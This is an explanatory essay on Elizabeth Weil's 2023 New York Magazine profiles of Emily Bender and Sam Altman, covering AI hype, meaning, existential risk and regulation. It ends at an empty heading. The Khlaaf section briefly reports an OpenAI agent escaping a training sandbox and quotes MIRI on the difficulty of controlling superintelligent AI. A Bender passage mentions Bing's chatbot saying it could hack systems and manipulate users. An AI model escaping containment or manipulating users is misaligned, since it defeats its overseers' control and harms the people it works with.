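# Elizabeth Weil's 2023 profiles of Emily Bender and Sam Altman: their treatment of AI hype and risk, and how they were received

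## The two profiles and the 2023 argument about AI

In 2023 New York Magazine published two long profiles by Elizabeth Weil of people who disagreed about artificial intelligence (AI). *You Are Not a Parrot*, published in March, is about Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who argues that chatbots do not understand language and that their makers encourage people to think they do. *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, published in September, is about the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In the months between the two profiles, the argument over AI reached the US Senate.

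Weil is a features writer at the magazine, not a technology reporter. According to her website, she previously covered California and climate for ProPublica and was a longtime writer-at-large for the New York Times Magazine. Longform's *Elizabeth Weil*, an index of her magazine work, includes profiles of skiers and runners, of a man who kayaked across an ocean at 70, and of a climate scientist whose warnings had worn out his wife. Most of these are character studies, as are the two AI pieces, which contain little technical assessment of language models. In May 2023 Weil also wrote about human misery on the streets of San Francisco. Longreads' *Spiraling in San Francisco's Doom Loop* (2023) praised that piece as one of the few national stories on the subject by a resident. The Altman profile describes the same streets, with driverless cars and sidewalk tents outside OpenAI's office.

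The Bender profile appeared online on 1 March 2023 and in the print issue of 27 February to 12 March. It concerns large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bender holds that such programs handle the form of language without its meaning. She has illustrated this view with an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable and a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability. People still imagine a mind behind the words. Weil recounts Bender's public debate with Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist who defines meaning more broadly, and a lecture Bender gave on dehumanization. By the end, Weil has moved from linguistics to the worry that society will lose the idea that all humans are equally worthy.

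The Altman profile went online on 25 September 2023 and ran in the issue of 25 September to 8 October under the shorter title *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*. The title refers to the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, to whom Altman had compared himself. Weil interviewed Altman at OpenAI in late August, but much of the piece draws on other people: friends, investors, critics, and his estranged sister Annie, whom Weil visited on Maui. She traces his life from suburban St. Louis through a start-up that never caught on and the presidency of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, to the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and a tour of 22 countries in 2023. She asks how far to trust a man who warns that his product may be catastrophic and goes on building it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman less than eight weeks after the profile went online, and he returned five days later.

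### What people were arguing about

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By Weil's account, a million people signed up within five days and 100 million within two months. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta had released another language model, Galactica, and withdrawn it after three days because it could not tell truth from falsehood. ChatGPT also made things up, but Altman released it anyway, arguing that the world needed to get used to the technology and decide together what to do about it. Millions of people encountered an LLM that winter, and arguments that specialists had been having for years suddenly had an audience.

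Some of those arguments were about *existential risk*, the possibility that AI kills humanity or permanently ends its control over its own future. Much of the organized worry about this came out of *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Part of the movement treats AI risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, describes the network that grew up around the idea: web forums, career advisers, professional forecasters, and competitions with prize pools of up to a million dollars. Ahmed criticizes that network but defines effective altruism fairly. Weil defines it more loosely in the Altman profile, as a philosophy that justified getting rich "by almost any means necessary" and looked forward to a Rapture-like merger of humans and machines. Altman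 did write about such a merger in 2017, but effective altruists as a group never shared that belief.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a less settled term. Roughly, it means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Altman has described it as equivalent to a "median human" you could hire as a co-worker, while OpenAI's formal definition sets a higher standard: a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition had financial consequences. As Bill Benzon pointed out in a comment under Ahmed's essay, OpenAI's board was responsible for deciding when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover anything past that point.

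The last term, *AI hype*, means claims about what AI can do or will soon do that go beyond the evidence. One of the main disputes about AI in 2023 was whether warnings of human extinction counted as hype.

### Doomsayers, reformers and warriors

On 9 October 2023, two weeks after the Altman profile, the security technologist Bruce Schneier reposted on his blog *AI Risks*, an essay he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders had written for the New York Times. They tried to sort the people arguing about AI into three groups by vocabulary, which they took as a clue to motive. The people they call doomsayers talk about AI "safety" and fear a superintelligent system that could wipe out or enslave humanity. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. Reformers talk about ethics or integrity and point to current harms, such as racist policing, software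 that marks down résumés that read as feminine, and the traumatic work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI at low pay. Warriors talk about security and economics. Some fear terrorists or China, and some, Schneier and Sanders think, simply want the money.

Schneier and Sanders do not give AI builders a separate faction. They remark that many doomsayers are themselves developing AI at full speed. They put Altman among the warriors, with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, because the regulation he asks for would be expensive to comply with and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups. They also include Reid Hoffman, an investor and former member of OpenAI's board, because he argued that the right response is to accelerate. This puts people who wanted to build quickly and saw little reason to wait in the same faction as the China hawks. Schneier and Sanders do not mention Bender,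 but they count Meredith Broussard and Joy Buolamwini as reformers, and Weil names both among the critics Bender began to learn from in 2016.

Schneier and Sanders's map favors the reformers, with whom they openly agree, and treats the doomsayers as people absorbed in the far future. A commenter on the post, Medo, objected that this was no longer true, because many people now expected human-level AI within ten years and so could find the danger urgent without any special concern for distant generations. That seems right, and it also counts against Ahmed, who describes the feared catastrophe as hundreds of years away. Altman is also hard to place when people are sorted by motive, since by October he had publicly endorsed the doomsayers' central claim.

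### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, three weeks after the Bender profile. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed that month, according to Goudarzi (2023), and the count later passed 31,000. The concerns in the letter range from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". To support the claim that AI poses profound risks, the letter cites research that includes the 2021 paper in which Bender and three co-authors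 introduced the term "stochastic parrot".

The co-authors rejected the letter. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that Mitchell, Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major issued a formal reply on 31 March objecting to "fearmongering and AI hype". The article also raised questions about the interests behind the letter. Elon Musk's foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, at about €3.5 million, and Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left it on poor terms.

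In the passage that Axbom (2023) quotes from the reply, the four say they are not surprised to see such a letter from a "longtermist" organization, meaning one that gives great weight to the far future, but are dismayed that so many computing professionals signed it. According to the summary by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they hold that the harms are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to require transparency, prevent exploitative labour practices and hold the builders of these systems accountable for them.

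The two sides were closer on policy than they sounded. The pause letter also calls for auditing, watermarks on synthetic material and liability when AI causes harm. They disagreed mainly about who or what the danger is. The letter locates it partly in a new kind of mind that nobody can control, while Bender and her co-authors see the danger as a set of companies and think talk of uncontrollable minds helps those companies avoid responsibility.

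Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May and proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. The Center kept the text short to make it widely known that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Its brevity also meant that a company head could sign it without changing anything at the company, whereas signers of the March letter had asked laboratories to stop some of their work.

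Bender answered on Twitter that people should be concerned about the real harms corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) included Bender's reply and a milder version of the same complaint, that AI could do damage across a whole society without threatening extinction, as social media already had.

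### Skeptics and builders

The labels "skeptic" and "builder" are poor guides to how frightened a person is of AI. Weil partly invites readers to contrast her two profiles in those terms, since she uses Altman as a foil in the Bender profile, months before he gets his own. A skeptic here denies that language models understand language and distrusts the industry's claims about them, while a builder develops, runs or finances advanced AI. In early 2023 Altman told an industry audience that the best case was "so unbelievably good" that he could hardly imagine it, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". By the end of May the heads of three leading laboratories had signed a warning about extinction.

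Bender is alarmed as well. In 2021 she and her co-authors wrote that applications built to imitate humans believably carry "risk of extreme harms". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Weil quotes in support of Bender, told Weil that the makers of "counterfeit people" should take the danger as seriously as physicists have taken nuclear war. Bender, though, thinks that people mistaking a text predictor for a person is enough to create the danger, even if the machine is not intelligent.

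Many skeptics go further and regard the warning of extinction as hype. They argue that a product that might destroy the world must be immensely powerful, or about to be, and a company seeking investors has reason to let people believe that. Talk of a future catastrophe also draws attention away from present harms that people could sue over. And if the remedy is an expensive licence, the leading companies can afford it. All of this could be true of Altman and the danger could still be real. Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence statement as university professors, so the argument from commercial motive is much weaker against them. But the statement contained no evidence, and it was reasonable for skeptics to ask for some.

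People given different labels also have things in common. Bender once worked on grammar software at a start-up, and she told Manning that she wanted "machines that are useful tools for humans". Manning is a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI, and he neither favours slowing the technology down nor thinks it possible. But he distrusts the companies' promises to police themselves and would like laws to restrain them, a position close to the reformers'.

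### The camps in late 2026

The camps of 2023 are still recognizable in late 2026. The Future of Life Institute has gone from asking for a pause to asking for a ban. More than 134,000 people have signed its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. Bender has not softened. Gleick's *Parrot in Machine* (2026) notes that she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". OpenAI still proposes policies, and critics still distrust it; in April 2026 Fortune reported that they saw its ideas about superintelligence as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position that fits none of the 2023 factions. They call AI transformative and expect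 its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence follows. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book against hype, so their view is hard to attribute to credulity.

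## The Bender profile: hype, meaning and the people who build chatbots

Weil opens with a thought experiment that Bender published in 2020 with Alexander Koller, another computational linguist. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and after enough listening it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. It starts answering in B's place. A suspects nothing until a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. O has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has no useful advice.

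Bender and Koller wanted to show that nobody, however clever, can learn what a language means from text alone. They treat a language as a system of signs, each pairing a form (a sound or a string of letters) with a meaning. O, like an LLM trained purely on text, receives only the forms, so it can learn only the patterns among them.

Weil goes beyond Bender and Koller's claim about meaning and adds one about accuracy, which is much easier to check. She writes that LLMs are "great at mimicry and bad at facts" because they have no access to the things that words refer to. She also calls them ideal bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speakers who care about being persuasive but not about being right.

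### The trouble with the bear

Several readers thought the bear was a bad example. A commenter called TR, responding to *Linguist vs. Chatbots*, a Language Hat blog post that recommended the profile, pointed out that most people have never fought a bear either. Their advice would come from things they had heard, which the octopus could have heard too. Another commenter there said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, already gave sensible advice about bear attacks if the prompt named the species. A reader of Bill Benzon's blog, New Savanna, suggested that the octopus could reason from sharks to bears and tell A to hide and camouflage herself.

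The octopus may fail because it has listened to only two castaways, who may never have mentioned bears, while an LLM has read a large part of what people have written about them. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice would still not prove understanding. But then the bear example doesn't support their argument, because if a bad answer shows that the octopus understands nothing and a good answer shows only that it is a better mimic, no answer could count as evidence of understanding.

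Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, was "disappointed" by the profile for a related reason. He read the octopus as a version of the Chinese Room, John Searle's 1980 thought experiment about a man who follows rules to produce Chinese replies without knowing Chinese, and thought such arguments assume what they set out to prove. Downes argued that if human thinking happens in a network of neurons, then it too is a matter of probabilities, and no separate part of the head contains meanings. This is a fair complaint about the octopus, but it doesn't show that chatbots understand anything. A brain might run on probabilities and still have much that a text predictor lacks, such as a body and other people to talk to.

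In *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs*, the blogger Jason Kottke (2023) recommended the whole profile and compared LLMs to his partly self-driving car, which he supervises as he would a precocious four-year-old at the wheel. He thinks it is dangerous to forget what the car is because it usually drives better than he does. His advice to keep supervising is sound even if the octopus argument is wrong.

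### Hype, and who is free to object to it

Weil lists specific complaints that Bender makes about AI hype: people should not use an LLM to "unredact" the Mueller Report, the 2019 report on Russian interference in the US election; an LLM cannot meaningfully testify in the Senate; and chatbots cannot form a "near-precise understanding" of the person typing. The Mueller example is the best of these, because the blacked-out names are not in the text and a program that predicts likely words can supply only likely names. Bender was still teaching this point in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), a lecture in Seattle, where she told her audience to ask whether a system's input contains enough information to produce an accurate output. That is a good test, and people can apply it without a theory of meaning.

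Weil's own argument about hype concerns money. A few companies employ or fund so many of the people who understand LLMs that hardly anyone is left who can object with authority. Bender can, since she has tenure and once turned down an Amazon recruiter without asking about the salary. Weil's evidence for the pressure on everyone else is the history of the paper that made "stochastic parrot" famous. In it Bender and her co-authors collected existing criticisms of LLMs: the biases they absorb, training data too large for anyone to inspect, the cost to the climate, and the way a model freezes the language of its training period. Google approved the paper, then withdrew approval and told its employees to take their names off. Timnit Gebru refused and lost her job. Margaret Mitchell signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and later lost hers, and both women believe Google was retaliating. (Weil writes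 that this happened after the paper came out in March 2021, but her own dates, December 2020 and February 2021, put both departures before it.)

Weil also repeats some hype herself. She writes that a handful of companies control what the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers called a "$15.7 trillion game changer of an industry". The firm's figure, from 2017, was a forecast of how much AI might add to the world economy by 2030, not the size of an existing industry.

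Bender has also long objected to the term "artificial intelligence". In the profile she prefers SALAMI, an Italian politician's joke acronym, because nobody would ask whether a SALAMI deserves human rights. Bender (2026) argues more soberly in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term, which John McCarthy and three colleagues coined for a grant proposal in 1955, has served as marketing ever since. She says it makes protein folding, chess programs and chatbots look like one technology. She is right that success at one of these is little evidence about the others, but that doesn't show that any of them is unimpressive.

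### A catastrophe without a superintelligence

Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it could hack into any system on the internet and manipulate its users. Bender told Weil that people can either suppose there is an agent inside with bad intentions, which she calls "the Terminator fantasy version", or ask why a company has built something that encourages them to imagine an agent.

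Bender prefers the second reading, which at this point sounds like a call for calm. But Weil later writes that blurring the line between humans and machines "has the power to unravel society", and the last paragraph includes the warning that a society full of undetectable fake people "will soon be no society at all". Daniel Dennett told her that making "counterfeit people" is at least as serious as counterfeiting money, a crime that states once punished with death. He thinks the makers of these fake people may be close to creating weapons against the stability of society, and he wants strict liability, so that a company pays for the harm even if no one can prove it was careless. The philosopher Judith Butler finds a "fascist form of the human" in the dream of perfecting people through AI.

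So the profile also contains a forecast of catastrophe. The evidence for it is thin, consisting of some unsettling conversations and the regrets of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966 and spent much of his later life warning about what he had started. Anyone who expects AI companies to support their claims about human extinction with evidence should expect the same of Weil.

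The profile's argument is weakest in its treatment of a man who questioned Bender after her lecture in Toronto. He wanted to separate being biologically human from being "a unit worthy of moral respect", and said he would happily be grouped with his dog. Bender answered that everyone who is human deserves a certain respect for that reason alone, and that much of what is wrong in the world comes from denying it. The blogger Language Hat wanted to "stand up and cheer". But the man had allowed that perhaps every human being deserves such respect, and was asking why, as philosophers who write about animals often do. Weil presents his view as leading to some people becoming a "superspecies", but nothing he said implies that. Extending moral concern to a machine might be foolish, but it would take a further argument to show that it reduces concern for other humans.

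### Altman's tweet

Four days after releasing ChatGPT, Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Weil treats this as an admission of how builders see people. She introduces him as a man so used to the "tech bubble" that he has lost sight of the world outside it. She also calls him a believer in the singularity, which she describes as a fantasy that humans and machines will soon become indistinguishable. Bender told Weil that she hears the parrot line constantly. Bender thinks people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they "devalue" themselves to match.

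The tweet was probably a joke, but it contains the same argument that Downes made at greater length. Language Hat advised anyone who hears the line at a party to "exit briskly". Bender's answer may be right about Altman's motive, but it doesn't address the argument.

### What Manning thinks meaning is

Weil misstates Christopher Manning's view, which makes him look worse than he should. She calls him Bender's "nemesis" and says he believes language "doesn't need to refer to anything outside itself". She also says that in a recent paper he "proposed the term distributional semantics" for the idea that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears.

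Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, did neither of these things. He used "distributional semantics" as the existing name for how most of his field already worked. Benzon spotted the problem at once, and assumed that Manning had never claimed the term as his own. The idea goes back at least to Zellig Harris, who argued in 1954 that words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings, and to J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that you know a word by the company it keeps. (New Savanna credits "Raymond Firth", who was an anthropologist.)

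Manning proposes that understanding a word means grasping its connections to other things, whether words or objects in the world. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one knows part of what the word means, and someone who has heard one played knows more. A person who has only read that it resembles an oboe also knows something, as does a person who has met the word only in a novel, where shehnai players sit at the entrance to a house before a wedding. The novel's reader may even know things about the word that the person holding the instrument doesn't. Meaning therefore comes in degrees, and text supplies some of it. Manning wrote that by this standard there is "no doubt" that language models learn meanings, though the meanings are often "very incomplete" and the models need other kinds of data, such as images.

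Piantadosi and Hill (2022) go further in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, arguing that much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts in the same mind. Many words mean something without referring to anything that exists. If they are right, you have to look at how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it has meanings; you cannot tell from its training data. TR made a similar point to Language Hat's readers, saying that it takes experiments to find out whether a model contains some picture of the world.

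Weil writes that "until recently" philosophers and linguists alike sided with Bender. Harris and Firth already count against that claim, and so does Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics*, his remark that a word's meaning is its use in the language is the central tenet of the distributional approach. Yet Bender also invoked Wittgenstein against Manning on their 2022 panel, and a reader posting as b_b on the discussion site Hubski thought Wittgenstein had settled the matter in her favour a century ago. Both sides can claim him because "use" can mean what people do with words together, as it does for Bender, or where the words occur, as it does in distributional work.

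She also has a stronger case than Manning on this point. He said on the panel that facial expressions and head tilts add only "marginal" information. b_b replied that the same two-word obscenity can be hostile, affectionate, incredulous or an invitation, and that often you can tell which only from the "marginal" part. Manning's network of connections explains how you might know what a shehnai is, but it explains much less about what somebody meant by mentioning one. Benzon wanted both the relations among words and the speaker's intention, which seems more promising than choosing between them.

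Weil reports that Manning is invested in the technology "literally", through his venture fund, while Bender has no financial stake. Readers should know this, but it doesn't affect whether the shehnai argument works. Bender's financial position has changed a little since. In 2025 she and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book against AI hype, and the book's *News* page lists Weil's profile first under "Notable". Bender now has something to sell too, though book royalties are hardly comparable to a venture fund.

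### Lemoine and the doll

Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 after he claimed that LaMDA, its language model, was sentient. He asked Weil to imagine a life-size sex doll with a chatbot inside, and whether it would be rape if the doll said no. Weil asked what happens if it isn't rape and the owner gets used to hearing no. Lemoine said this was one of the most important points. He argued that, whether or not the machines are people, users who cannot tell the difference will learn to treat things that seem like people as if they were not.

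Weil says that this is Bender's point. Yet her closing lines group Lemoine with the "grown men, sipping tea" who imagine raping talking dolls and think "that maybe you are one too". He had said nothing like that about her. TR thought that the profile presented him as a "creepy tech bro" while using an argument Bender would accept, and a second commenter on Language Hat agreed that the passage was muddled. Another found Lemoine hard to take seriously because of his history as a self-described mystic and priest. TR is right about the argument, because although Lemoine and Bender disagree about what is inside the machine, they agree about what it may do to the people who use it.

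Weil gives David Gunkel, who wrote the book *Robot Rights* (2018), a similar introduction, mentioning sunglasses that make him look like a cop. He told her that some legal scholars want to apply Roman slave law to AI. Under that law, as he explained it, a slave doing business counted as a legal person and the owner was not responsible. Applying it to AI would let AI companies avoid the liability Dennett wants to impose on them. Weil follows this immediately with the remark that life is full of crackpots.

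### Praise, and a quarrel among skeptics

Bender liked the profile. On 10 March 2023, after Noam Chomsky had co-written a New York Times op-ed against ChatGPT, she complained that the world's most famous linguist had got the subject "largely wrong". She linked to Weil's piece with the words "read this, not that" and thanked Weil for her reporting. Enge called the profile "a great piece" in *Human vs. Parrot*, and Cory Doctorow recommended it to his Twitter followers for a sense of Bender's position.

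The Chomsky thread annoyed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs. In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, he accused Bender of "sneering condescension" and of dismissing the debate over innate grammar without an argument, and he noted that the article she told people to read instead was about her. He also thought she owed Chomsky some credit, since Chomsky had attacked statistical models of language in the early 1960s. Bender and Marcus agree that LLMs do not understand the world, but they disagree about what people have that LLMs lack. Marcus emphasizes abstract representations in the mind, and Bender interaction between people.

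Readers on Hubski argued over whether ChatGPT works anything like a brain. malen, a consultant with a statistics degree, corrected another user's claims that LLMs are lookup tables and cannot keep learning, and was told "I have nothing to learn from you". b_b said ChatGPT had cut a literature search for an experiment from perhaps five or ten hours to about twenty minutes, but still thought of it as the moral equivalent of Microsoft Word.

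### Mimicry and facts in 2026

"Great at mimicry and bad at facts" was a reasonable description of chatbots in March 2023, but it describes the best models now poorly. By late 2026 AI systems had proved major theorems that mathematicians had not managed to prove, which mimicry can't explain because there were no proofs to mimic.

Bender went further than Weil in a November 2024 lecture. "When output is correct, that is just by chance," she said, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, and she compared asking an LLM a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, her claim is false. Chatbots still make things up, but they couldn't prove a major theorem by luck. A more charitable reading is that she meant nothing in their training aims at truth, which was roughly true of the models she and Koller wrote about.

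In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper says she thinks "stochastic parrot" fits a raw language model but misleads people about the finished one. She installed GPT-2, a 2019 model that has learned only to continue text, and typed a question about who was president in 1880. It continued with invented history about a politician elected to Congress in 1887. Companies now train such models further, first to follow instructions and then to prefer answers that people or automated checks approve of, including accurate ones. A reader objected that every LLM still predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every stage, and that the extra training only shifts the predictions. That is correct, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at those predictions. For example, being able to do the mathematics helps a model reliably predict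 the last line of a proof.

Manning underestimated the models as well. In 2022 Manning expected them to remain without "a human-level ability for careful logical or causal reasoning".

Bender still holds her separate claim about meaning. In 2025 she debated OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck on whether chatbots understand, at an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*. She used the octopus again in her February 2026 lecture, with the slogan "The meaning is not in the text". Bender argued that knowing a language gets you from a sentence to its conventional meaning, which is only the first step. If you wonder aloud whether to take an umbrella and ask if it is raining, and I say yes, you conclude that I think you should take it. I can object that I never said so, and we have to work out together what I committed myself to. On this account, meaning something requires a speaker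 who can make commitments and a listener who can hold the speaker to them.

Proving a theorem doesn't refute Bender's claim that chatbots don't mean anything by what they write. Mathematics may even be the case that best fits her view, since a computer can check a formal proof without knowing what any of the symbols stand for. But Weil also used this lack of meaning to explain why chatbots get facts wrong, and that explanation now looks weaker. If a system can do original mathematics without meaning anything by it, the lack of meaning is little help in predicting where the system will fail.

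The models are also no longer limited to text, as the octopus was. Piper describes asking Claude to repair a video game that had crashed. It found her screenshot, read the error message in the image and fixed the code, and the game ran. Bender and Koller allowed in 2020 that a learner given more than text might pick up some meaning. They did not say how much more it would need, and reading a screenshot is very different from dealing with the bear attack in their thought experiment.

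## The Altman profile: existential risk, regulation and character

Altman was comparing himself to J. Robert Oppenheimer well before New York Magazine put the comparison in a headline. He told reporters that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday. He also paraphrased the physicist to Cade Metz for the New York Times profile *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be* (2023): "Technology happens because it's possible." Weil uses Altman's tweets to turn the comparison against him.

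In the summer of 2023 Altman asked his Twitter followers whether he should see *Barbie* or *Oppenheimer*, and 83 percent chose *Oppenheimer*. The next morning he said he had hoped the film would inspire children to become physicists, but it "really missed the mark on that". Weil finds this baffling from a man who had spent years drawing parallels with Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer was ashamed of the bomb for the second half of his life, and the film twice includes his line about becoming Death. She thinks Altman can't have expected a work of boosterism.

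She also quotes a tweet that complicates her case, in which Altman said he thought *The Social Network* had inspired start-up founders. That film is unkind to Mark Zuckerberg, so Altman wasn't asking for flattery. Still, he seems to have judged *Oppenheimer*, a three-hour film about guilt, by how many people it would inspire to become physicists, which is an odd standard.

Weil could have made more use of Oppenheimer's career after the war. In 1946 he helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, got much weaker powers. Altman wanted something similar for AI. He asked for it before the dangerous technology existed, but he was also running a company trying to build it.

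### An atomic agency for AI

Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, set out the idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), posted on 22 May during Altman's world tour. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outdo experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed that any project above some threshold of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help the authority with this oversight. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI improves each year.

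Weil does not mention that Altman and his co-founders wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold, or that they thought the risks of existing systems "commensurate with other Internet technologies". Of everything in the proposal, these points would have helped her critics most. A reader of the profile might think Altman wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate ChatGPT, when he wanted it to regulate ChatGPT's more capable successors.

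Weil writes that Altman's proposal "annoyed experts to no end". Jathan Sadowski, a technology writer and podcaster and one of two people she quotes on it, thinks Altman asks for a complex, specialized agency "knowing damn well that that agency will never get created". Sadowski adds that if somebody does create one, that suits Altman too, because he will have shaped it.

As it stands, nothing could count against this theory, because the absence of an agency would be taken to show that Altman was bluffing and the creation of one that he rigged it. But there was better evidence for Sadowski's suspicion than anything Weil reports. Three months before her profile, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents to show that the company had worked to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied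 for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, the company successfully argued that regulators should not class its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict legal requirements. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022 and that it supported their goal.

The lobbying doesn't contradict the May proposal, since in both cases OpenAI wanted light rules for present products. It had asked for heavy rules only for products it did not yet have. That position placed very little burden on the company, so a milder version of Sadowski's complaint survives, and readers can accept it without knowing what Altman privately expects.

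People who take existential risk seriously can answer that Altman's motives don't matter much here. If the largest AI projects might get out of control, somebody should inspect them, whatever Altman hopes to gain. Some of these people had their own complaint about him. A commenter on *“Governance of superintelligence” by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to the "bonkers crazy" claim that the best thing OpenAI can do is make as much progress in capabilities as possible. Altman and his co-founders had argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. The commenter's objection is harder to dismiss than Sadowski's because the commenter takes Altman at his word. If Altman believes the danger is that great, he needs a good reason to hurry toward it, and the difficulty of stopping everyone else is not obviously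 one.

### Khlaaf's engineering objections

Heidy Khlaaf, who evaluates safety protocols for drones and nuclear power plants, told Weil that engineers can't reduce a risk until they have defined precisely what a technology can do and how it might cause harm. Altman talks about the risks in general terms. Weil lists some of the things he might mean, each of which would need a different remedy: somebody uses AI to invent a superbug, somebody uses it to launch nuclear weapons, or the AI itself turns against people.

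This is a fair criticism of Altman and of the May proposal, which gives no threshold. It does less to undermine the worry itself, because other people can supply the detail. One remedy for the superbug is to require gene synthesis companies to screen what they sell, and in 2026 OpenAI itself endorsed a California bill that would do so. The third scenario is much harder to specify, since it concerns machines nobody has built.

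Khlaaf also thinks that no new agency is necessary, and that copyright law should cover AI that companies build from copyrighted work while aviation regulators deal with AI in aircraft. This makes sense for most of what AI does. But *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the extinction argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, begins with the leading companies' stated goal of AI that can do anything a human can, which no list of uses covers. A model can also misbehave before anyone has put it to a use, when an aviation regulator would have no say. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an OpenAI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and that the company says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models.

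In her last objection, she asks how a company that can't keep its system from discriminating against Black people will stop that system from destroying humanity. Small faults compound in engineering, and she says a minor software bug can take out New York's electric grid.

MIRI would largely agree. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 admission by OpenAI's Jan Leike and Sutskever that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". They explained that current methods depend on human supervision, and people won't be able to supervise an AI much smarter than they are. On this view, a chatbot that discriminates despite its makers' efforts is a small piece of evidence for the danger Altman describes, even if it is also a reason to distrust him.

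Khlaaf and MIRI disagree mainly about why the companies fail. Khlaaf says they have the money and the engineering knowledge to reduce these harms, and that "electing not to do it is a choice". MIRI thinks nobody knows how to do this for superintelligence. Khlaaf is surely right about some present harms, since a company can always decline to sell a hiring tool that fails its tests. MIRI recommends roughly the same approach to superintelligence, which is to decline to build it.

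### Plus epsilon

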